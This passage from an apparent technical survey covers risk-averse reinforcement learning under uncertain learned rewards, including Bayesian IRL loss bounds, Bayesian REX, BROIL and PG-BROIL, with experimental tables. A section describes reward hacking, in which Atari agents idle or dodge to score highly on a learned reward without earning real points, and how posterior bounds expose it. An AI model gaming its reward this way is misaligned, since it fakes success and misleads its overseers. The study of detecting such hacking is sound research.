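For H = 10, lowering α from 1 to 0.05 multiplies the bound by about 14 million. The agent would need about 200 trillion times as many episodes to keep the same guaranteed average shortfall. Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound that grows as α^(−(H−1)/2) for linear transitions and known rewards, so the exponential dependence on H is unavoidable in general. The bad events that dominate the objective can form sequences that an agent almost never observes. The term in m can add to the problem, since 1/√m is about 148 with the Bradley–Terry formula and total rewards of up to 10 points.

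These results have limited relevance to a single written answer. Chaudhary and colleagues treat each token as an action, and the next state is the text so far plus that token. A deterministic policy therefore faces no randomness, and iterated CVaR reduces to the ordinary total reward. In a long conversation, the user's replies could introduce randomness.

The algorithm also plans optimistically, using the plausible reward function that gives the highest value in each episode. This helps it explore and learn, but a risk-averse algorithm would instead avoid actions that some plausible reward functions score badly. The guarantee no longer applies if annotators share a bias that the choice formula leaves out.

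### Tails over language reward functions

A brief literature search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that applies CVaR to a posterior over language reward functions and trains a policy on the result. *RewardUQ* compares suitable approximations but does not train policies. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tune language models with a method that accounts for the variance of the reward but does not use a tail measure, and they report consistently lower empirical risk than with ordinary fine-tuning.

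*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* by Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) contains the closest match, a test of reward models. The test applies the MCMC method that Brown, Coleman and colleagues developed for Atari games to the last layer of a 7-billion-weight language preference model. It then scores each answer to a jailbreak prompt by a low quantile of its rewards across the sampled reward functions. This score concerns the tail across reward functions, but it is a quantile, and the test does not train a policy on it.

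The main method of Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues produces a set of reward functions for different groups of annotators. It starts with random candidates and goes through the comparisons in random order. At each comparison, it discards the candidates that rank the pair wrongly, unless all of them do. Repeating this with new orders and small random changes to the candidates yields a varied set.

Keeping whole reward functions preserves information that separate reward distributions for each answer lose. Suppose two groups each rate two steps of a conversation as +1 or −1. If one group likes both steps and the other dislikes both, their totals are 2 and −2. If each group likes a different step and dislikes the other, both totals are 0. The distribution of ratings at each step is the same in both cases, but only in the first does one group dislike the whole conversation.

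The PPO experiments that used the minimum reward over an ensemble already trained language models on a crude version of the tail over reward functions, but they took the minimum separately for each answer. Applying CVaR to the whole policy would mean averaging the rewards over a batch under each sampled function, then training on the functions with the lowest averages. With a Bayesian last layer, sampling hundreds of functions would add little computation.

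## Risk-averse control with learned rewards

In robotics and game playing, researchers have applied tail measures directly to posteriors over reward functions. Their reward functions have between 2 and 64 adjustable weights, few enough for MCMC to sample the posterior without assuming its shape. Most of these agents learn from task demonstrations or comparisons between them, and must then act in situations the demonstrations did not cover.

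### Bounds on what a policy could lose

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning infers reward functions from a demonstrator's actions, on the assumption that better actions are more likely. Let Q_R(s, a) be the highest total reward that an agent can expect under reward function R after taking action a in state s. The likelihood of the demonstrated actions D is then

P(D | R) = Π e^(c · Q_R(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(c · Q_R(s, b)),

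where the product runs over the demonstrated steps and the sum over the available actions. If c = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and a large c means that the demonstrator almost always picks the best action. For every change to the reward weights that it considers, an MCMC sampler has to solve the planning problem again to find the new Q-values, so the method suits only small environments.

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used these samples to bound a policy's loss, which is the return of the best policy for the true reward function minus the return of the policy in question. They compute the loss under each sampled reward function, sort the results and report a high quantile. This is value at risk applied to losses instead of rewards. To allow for the limited number of samples N, they move slightly further into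 the tail. For 95 per cent confidence in the 95th percentile, they take the loss at position

0.95N + 1.645 · √(0.0475N) − 0.5,

rounded up. Their chains left 495 samples, so the bound was the 478th smallest loss.

They tested the bounds on 200 random navigation tasks, each on a 9-by-9 grid with eight types of terrain whose rewards the agent did not know. The bound on the 95th percentile held in 98 per cent of tests, and the bound on the 99th percentile held in all of them. The first averaged 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. An earlier theoretical guarantee gave 143 and 48, which is no help, since no policy can lose more than 10 points on these tasks. (The absolute values of the reward weights sum to 1, so two cells' rewards differ by at most 1, and a discount factor of 0.9 limits the total difference to 10.)

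These conditions favoured the method, because the true rewards came from its prior and the demonstrator acted optimally. In another test, the demonstrator took a random action a fifth of the time. Bounds computed with c above 1 and up to 10 remained highly accurate, but with c = 50 they often underestimated the loss. Under the formula, an action worth 0.1 less than the best one is 0.37 times as likely as the best one at c = 10 and 0.007 times as likely at c = 50. At c = 50, the sampler therefore favours reward functions that make the random actions look like good choices.

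Brown and Niekum used a driving simulation to show why the posterior matters. After a single demonstration of safe driving, they compared their bound with one that assumes the worst possible reward function, however improbable.

| Policy | Collisions | Posterior bound on loss | Worst-case bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
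| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last because it puts all the reward weight on the feature whose frequency differs most from the demonstration, which here is the choice of lane. The posterior bound gives that reward function little weight because the demonstrated actions make it unlikely.

### Bayesian REX

Bayesian REX, Brown and colleagues' method for Atari games, avoids the planning step. It learns from comparisons between demonstrations, so it can compute the likelihood of a reward function by adding up that function's rewards along each demonstration.

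1. Train a network to turn four consecutive screen images into 64 features. The network learns to predict which of two demonstrations is better, which action the player took, what happens next, and how much time separates two screens. It also learns to reconstruct the images.
2. Freeze the network and add up the features over each demonstration. The reward of a screen is a weighted sum of its features, so the total reward of a demonstration is the same weighted sum of these totals.
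3. Sample weight vectors of length 1 by MCMC, using the Bradley–Terry likelihood.
4. To evaluate a policy, play 100 games with it and average the feature totals. Multiplying this average by each sampled weight vector gives the policy's expected return under each reward function. The 5 per cent quantile of these returns is the lower bound.

Step 4 averages over games first, so the bound comes from the tail of the distribution over reward functions and applies to the policy as a whole. With 12 demonstrations and the 66 comparisons between them, drawing 100,000 samples took about five minutes on a laptop. Brown and colleagues estimate that the older method would need more than ten hours on a graphics processor for a single sample, or over a century for 100,000.

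Policies trained on the posterior's mean reward function and policies trained on its most probable one both outscored the best demonstration in all five games tested, but neither kind of training used a tail measure. The rankings also came from the true game scores, so these experiments did not test the effect of mistaken labels.

### Do the bounds expose reward hacking?

In many Atari games, an agent that survives longer also scores more. A learned reward may therefore favor survival, and a policy can exploit this by doing nothing. Brown and colleagues compared such a policy, which never scores a point, with four policies trained to different levels on the true score.

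| Game | Mean return, doing nothing | Mean return, four real policies | Lower bound, doing nothing | Lower bound, four real policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 102.5 | 17.1 to 57.6 | −1,557.1 | 7.9 to 31.5 |
| Breakout | 41.2 | 1.5 to 13.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 6.2 |
| Seaquest | 2,471.6 | 24.3 to 56.0 | 842.5 | 10.8 to 25.4 |
| Enduro | 245.9 | 324.7 to 526.2 | −31.7 | 48.2 to 192.9 |
| Space Invaders | 18.8 | 45.1 to 150.5 | 3.8 | 20.6 to 63.8 |

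In Enduro and Space Invaders, the mean already ranks the idle policy last, so caution was unnecessary. In the other three games, the mean ranks it first. The lower bound corrects this completely in Beam Rider and partly in Breakout, where the idle policy still ranks above the weakest real one. The bound fails in Seaquest, where its value for the idle policy is more than thirty times its value for the best real policy.

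The episode lengths help explain these results. The idle policy lasted 99,994 steps in both Beam Rider and Seaquest, while the real policies lasted at most 2,965. In Beam Rider, some sampled reward functions give waiting a small penalty per step, which adds up to a large loss over almost 100,000 steps. In Seaquest, the mean reward per step is about 0.025 for the idle policy and the three strongest real ones, so their mean returns depend mostly on episode length. The idle policy's return there is positive even at the 5 per cent quantile.

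Adding one ranked segment of idle play to the Seaquest data lowered the idle policy's bound to −578, below the bound of every real policy. The features could therefore distinguish idling from playing. The original samples contained too few reward functions that penalise idling, either because the posterior gave such functions little probability or because the chain had not reached them.

The bound can also reject a very good policy. In Breakout, the policy trained on the most probable reward function scored 401 points, about ten times as many as the best of the four comparison policies. It had the highest mean return, 98.2, but its lower bound was −370. The best demonstration had scored 32, so the data contained no evidence about breaking the upper layers of bricks. Choosing by the bound would have selected a policy that scores 41. Brown and colleagues then ranked one game by the strong policy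 above the demonstrations and one by the idle policy below them. The strong policy's bound rose to 289, and the idle policy's became −13.5. In this case, the uncertainty was more useful for deciding which new rankings to collect than for choosing a policy immediately.

Another test in Beam Rider evaluated policies optimised against a learned reward. One had learned to move left and right to stay between the enemies' lines of fire, but it scored no points. Over 2,000 steps, this policy correctly received the lowest bound, 10.2. But the bound was 38.1 for a policy trained on the current learned reward and only 19.5 for one trained on the true score, although the second scored more than three times as many points. The bound was therefore too high for the policy optimised against the reward from the posterior used to compute it.

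Brown and colleagues repeated the evaluation with an ensemble of five networks and with MC dropout. Dropout ranked the idle policy below the four real ones in only two of the five games. The ensemble did so in all five, but its mean was enough to do this without the tail. Its lower bounds also ranked the real policies poorly, and in Beam Rider and Breakout the best of the four had the lowest bound. Part of the reason may be that the ensemble's quantile was taken over individual episodes as well as networks, which mixes luck within an episode with uncertainty about the reward.

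### BROIL: optimising over sampled rewards

A bound can only compare policies that already exist. BROIL, which Brown and colleagues introduced in the paper with the example of the autonomous car, searches for the best policy directly. Suppose there are N sampled reward functions and v_i is the policy's expected return under the i-th. BROIL maximises

m · (mean of v_i) + (1 − m) · (CVaR_α of v_i),

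where m is between 0 and 1. At m = 1 the agent is risk-neutral, and at m = 0 it considers only the tail.

For a small environment with known dynamics, this is a linear program. Its variables are the threshold in the CVaR formula and the discounted counts of how often the policy takes each action in each state. The return under any reward function is a weighted sum of these counts. The constraints require the visits to each state to match the arrivals there. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a personal computer.

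In their first test, an agent maintains an ageing machine. In each of four states, it either replaces parts at a high cost or does nothing. Doing nothing costs little on average, but its cost has a long tail that grows with the machine's age. With 2,000 reward functions drawn from a given prior and α = 0.01, the risk-neutral policy never replaced parts. The fully cautious policy always replaced them in the oldest state and randomised between the two actions in the two states before it. Randomising can be a good hedge when tail risk is measured for the policy as a whole, as in the earlier example of a policy that gives two answers equally often.

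In the second test, a demonstrator crossed a small grid while avoiding red cells. The agent then had to navigate from a part of the grid the demonstration had not covered, where a shortcut led through red cells. The demonstration suggested that red was worse than white but not by how much. With α = 0.05, the risk-neutral policy took the shortcut. The fully cautious policy also crossed one red cell, because some sampled reward functions penalized white cells too, so a detour would have incurred a large penalty under them.

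A second version of BROIL subtracts the demonstrator's return under each reward function before computing CVaR. When set to full caution, this version avoided red. A reward function that penalizes every cell heavily also lowers the demonstrator's return, so the subtraction removes much of its effect. The remaining risk is doing worse than the demonstrator, who never stepped on red. Which version counts as cautious therefore depends on the reference point, as it did for penalties on uncertain answers.

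Brown and colleagues report that BROIL outperformed two earlier methods on mean return and CVaR in the grid. They computed these figures over the same posterior that BROIL had optimised against, so the comparison confirms that the optimisation works but does not test whether the posterior was right.

### PG-BROIL: the policy-gradient form

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous movements and unknown dynamics. Its algorithm, PG-BROIL, repeats four steps.

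1. Run the current policy and record its behaviour.
2. Compute its average return under every sampled reward function, using the same recordings.
3. Find the CVaR threshold by trying each of these returns in turn.
4. Update the policy by ordinary policy gradients, multiplying the weight of each reward function by m + (1 − m)/α if its return is at or below the threshold, and by m otherwise.

With 100 equally probable reward functions, α = 0.05 and m = 0.5, the five worst each have a multiplier of 10.5 and the others 0.5, so the five worst make up just over half of the total weight. Which five are worst can change from one update to the next as the policy improves. The method needs more computation than ordinary training but no additional experience in the environment, which is often scarcer.

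Javed and colleagues first supplied the distribution over rewards themselves. In one task, a simulated robot could take a shortcut through a grey region that was worth 5 points on average but carried a 5 per cent chance of a 500-point loss. The robot went straight through when m was high and almost entirely avoided the region when m was low. But training became unstable at m = 0, and the policy was worse on both mean return and CVaR than the one trained with m = 0.2. Replacing CVaR with entropic risk, which changes more smoothly, gave similar results.

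In the next experiments, the robot used Bayesian REX to infer rewards from a few comparisons, with two or three hand-made features. The table compares PG-BROIL with policies trained on either a single fitted reward function or the posterior mean.

| Task and measure | Single fitted function | Posterior mean | PG-BROIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubbish collection: pieces collected | 2.6 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| Rubbish collection: steps in forbidden area | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
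| Robot arm: steps at the target | 16.8 | 94.5 | 102.0 |
| Robot arm: steps in uncertain area | 28.4 | 13.5 | 1.7 |

The robot-arm task is the clearer test of the argument for caution. None of the demonstrations entered the uncertain area, so its reward weight ranged from −1 to +1 across the posterior. The mean weight was slightly positive, which encouraged the risk-neutral agent to enter. PG-BROIL, with α = 0.1 and m = 0.15, mostly stayed out and still reached the target. However, the results varied widely between episodes and came from only three training runs, so the small difference in time at the target could be due to chance.

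The rubbish-collection result is harder to interpret. The posterior mean gave about equal weight to collecting rubbish and to staying in the permitted area, where the rubbish appeared. A policy that did both would have earned more than one that only stayed there, so the risk-neutral agent probably failed at least partly because of poor optimisation. Javed and colleagues suspect that training on the single fitted function got stuck in this way. Many of the sampled functions put a negative weight on staying in the area, so collecting rubbish was the cautious agent's main reliable source of reward. CVaR may therefore have helped by making the task easier to learn.

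In Atari Boxing, PG-BROIL landed on average 23.9 more punches than it received, while the best of five other methods landed 1.7 more. The risk-neutral policies stayed close to the opponent to land punches and did not account for the risk of being hit. Javed and colleagues report that the best value of m was 0.3 for Boxing and 0.8 for rubbish collection. A developer would need other evidence about the true reward to choose between such different settings.

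The experiments also included RAIL, which applies CVaR to the agent's trajectories under a single learned reward. In the rubbish task it collected 1.1 pieces and spent 2.2 steps in the forbidden area, much worse than PG-BROIL on both measures. This fits the distinction between tail risk over trajectories and tail risk over reward functions, although RAIL also had less information, since it learned only from the better demonstration in each pair.

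### Agents that are unsure how the world works

An agent may also be unsure about the dynamics of its environment, or how its actions change the state. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis averaged over chance within each candidate environment before applying a risk measure. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) instead applies CVaR to the total return over both chance and uncertainty about the dynamics. The agent knows the reward function and updates its beliefs about the dynamics as it acts.

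As before, CVaR equals the expected return against an adversary that can multiply probabilities by up to 1/α. Rigter and colleagues prove that the adversary can split this factor between making bad dynamics more likely and making unlucky events more likely within given dynamics. At α = 0.05 the factor is 20, so the adversary could make bad dynamics four times as likely and an unlucky sequence of events within them five times as likely.

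A betting game illustrates why the agent has to keep the whole distribution over dynamics. The agent starts with 10 units of money and can place six bets. The probability of winning is unknown but has a mean of 10/11. If it were exactly 10/11, the agent would lose all six bets about once in 1.8 million games. Under the actual prior, which puts most of its weight close to 0 or 1, this happens in 1.9 per cent of games. A planner that replaced the distribution with its mean and maximised CVaR at α = 0.03 still lost everything in its worst 3 per cent of games. At the same α, the method of Rigter and colleagues hardly bet, and kept an average of 9.98 units in its worst 3 per cent.

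They also simulated a car choosing a route on roads with unknown traffic, where an ordinary Bayesian planner served as the risk-neutral baseline.

| Planner | CVaR at α = 0.03 | CVaR at α = 0.2 | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 5.6 | 21.5 | 50.2 |
| Risk-averse, α = 0.2 | 18.9 | 27.8 | 38.3 |
| Risk-averse, α = 0.03 | 23.5 | 25.4 | 29.6 |

The cautious planner reduced the bad outcomes but made the average outcome considerably worse. Each test drew the true dynamics from the planner's prior, so the planner's beliefs were correct by design, as in the tests of Brown and Niekum. The method searches a tree of possible futures and updates the posterior at every node, which rules out complicated priors and large environments.

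An agent can reduce its uncertainty about dynamics by acting. A driver who tries a road finds out how busy it is, and in the betting game one lost bet lowers the estimated chance of winning the next from 91 to 45 per cent. But an agent with a learned reward function doesn't observe the true reward of its actions, so more experience alone won't resolve its uncertainty about rewards. It has to ask people, as in the Breakout experiment.

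### Why small posteriors help, and what they leave out

These methods have only a few reward weights to sample, so they avoid some of the approximation errors that affect large reward models. Because the reward is linear in those weights, they can also compute the tail for the whole policy from one set of recorded behaviour, instead of penalising each action separately.

Even at this scale, a long sampling run can yield few independent samples. In four of the five Atari games, Bayesian REX changed each of the 64 weights by about 0.005 per step. If the chain accepted every proposal, it would need about 1,300 steps to lose most of its correlation with an earlier position in directions that the comparisons do not constrain. In those directions, a run of 200,000 steps would be equivalent to only about 80 independent samples, and the estimate of the 5 per cent quantile would depend on about four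 of them.

There are also many such directions, because the comparisons depend only on differences between the feature totals of 12 demonstrations, which span at most 11 of the 64 dimensions. Along the other 53 or more, the prior determines the posterior, and it includes a rule that the worst demonstration must not have a negative return. The 66 comparisons all follow from a single ranking of the demonstrations, but the likelihood treats them as independent evidence, so the posterior is probably too narrow in the directions that the data do cover.

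The features are also fixed in advance, a more basic limitation that last-layer methods for language models share. In the robot-arm task, Javed and colleagues provided a feature for the uncertain area. If the weight on it were spread evenly between −1 and 1, one step in the area would have a CVaR of −0.9 at α = 0.1. Without that feature, every sampled reward function would give the step a reward of 0, so even the most cautious agent would have no reason to avoid it.

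The Atari features are learned, so nobody has to list the hazards in advance, but their quality varies. When Brown and colleagues trained the features without the comparisons, the policies scored zero in Enduro and fewer than 200 points in Beam Rider, compared with over 5,000 for the full method. In Space Invaders, the images reconstructed from the features seemed to omit the player's ship, although the features may still have encoded it. The network learned from the same 12 demonstrations as the posterior and may not have represented situations outside them. Brown and colleagues suggest adding exploratory play to the feature training and leave detecting missing relevant features to future work.
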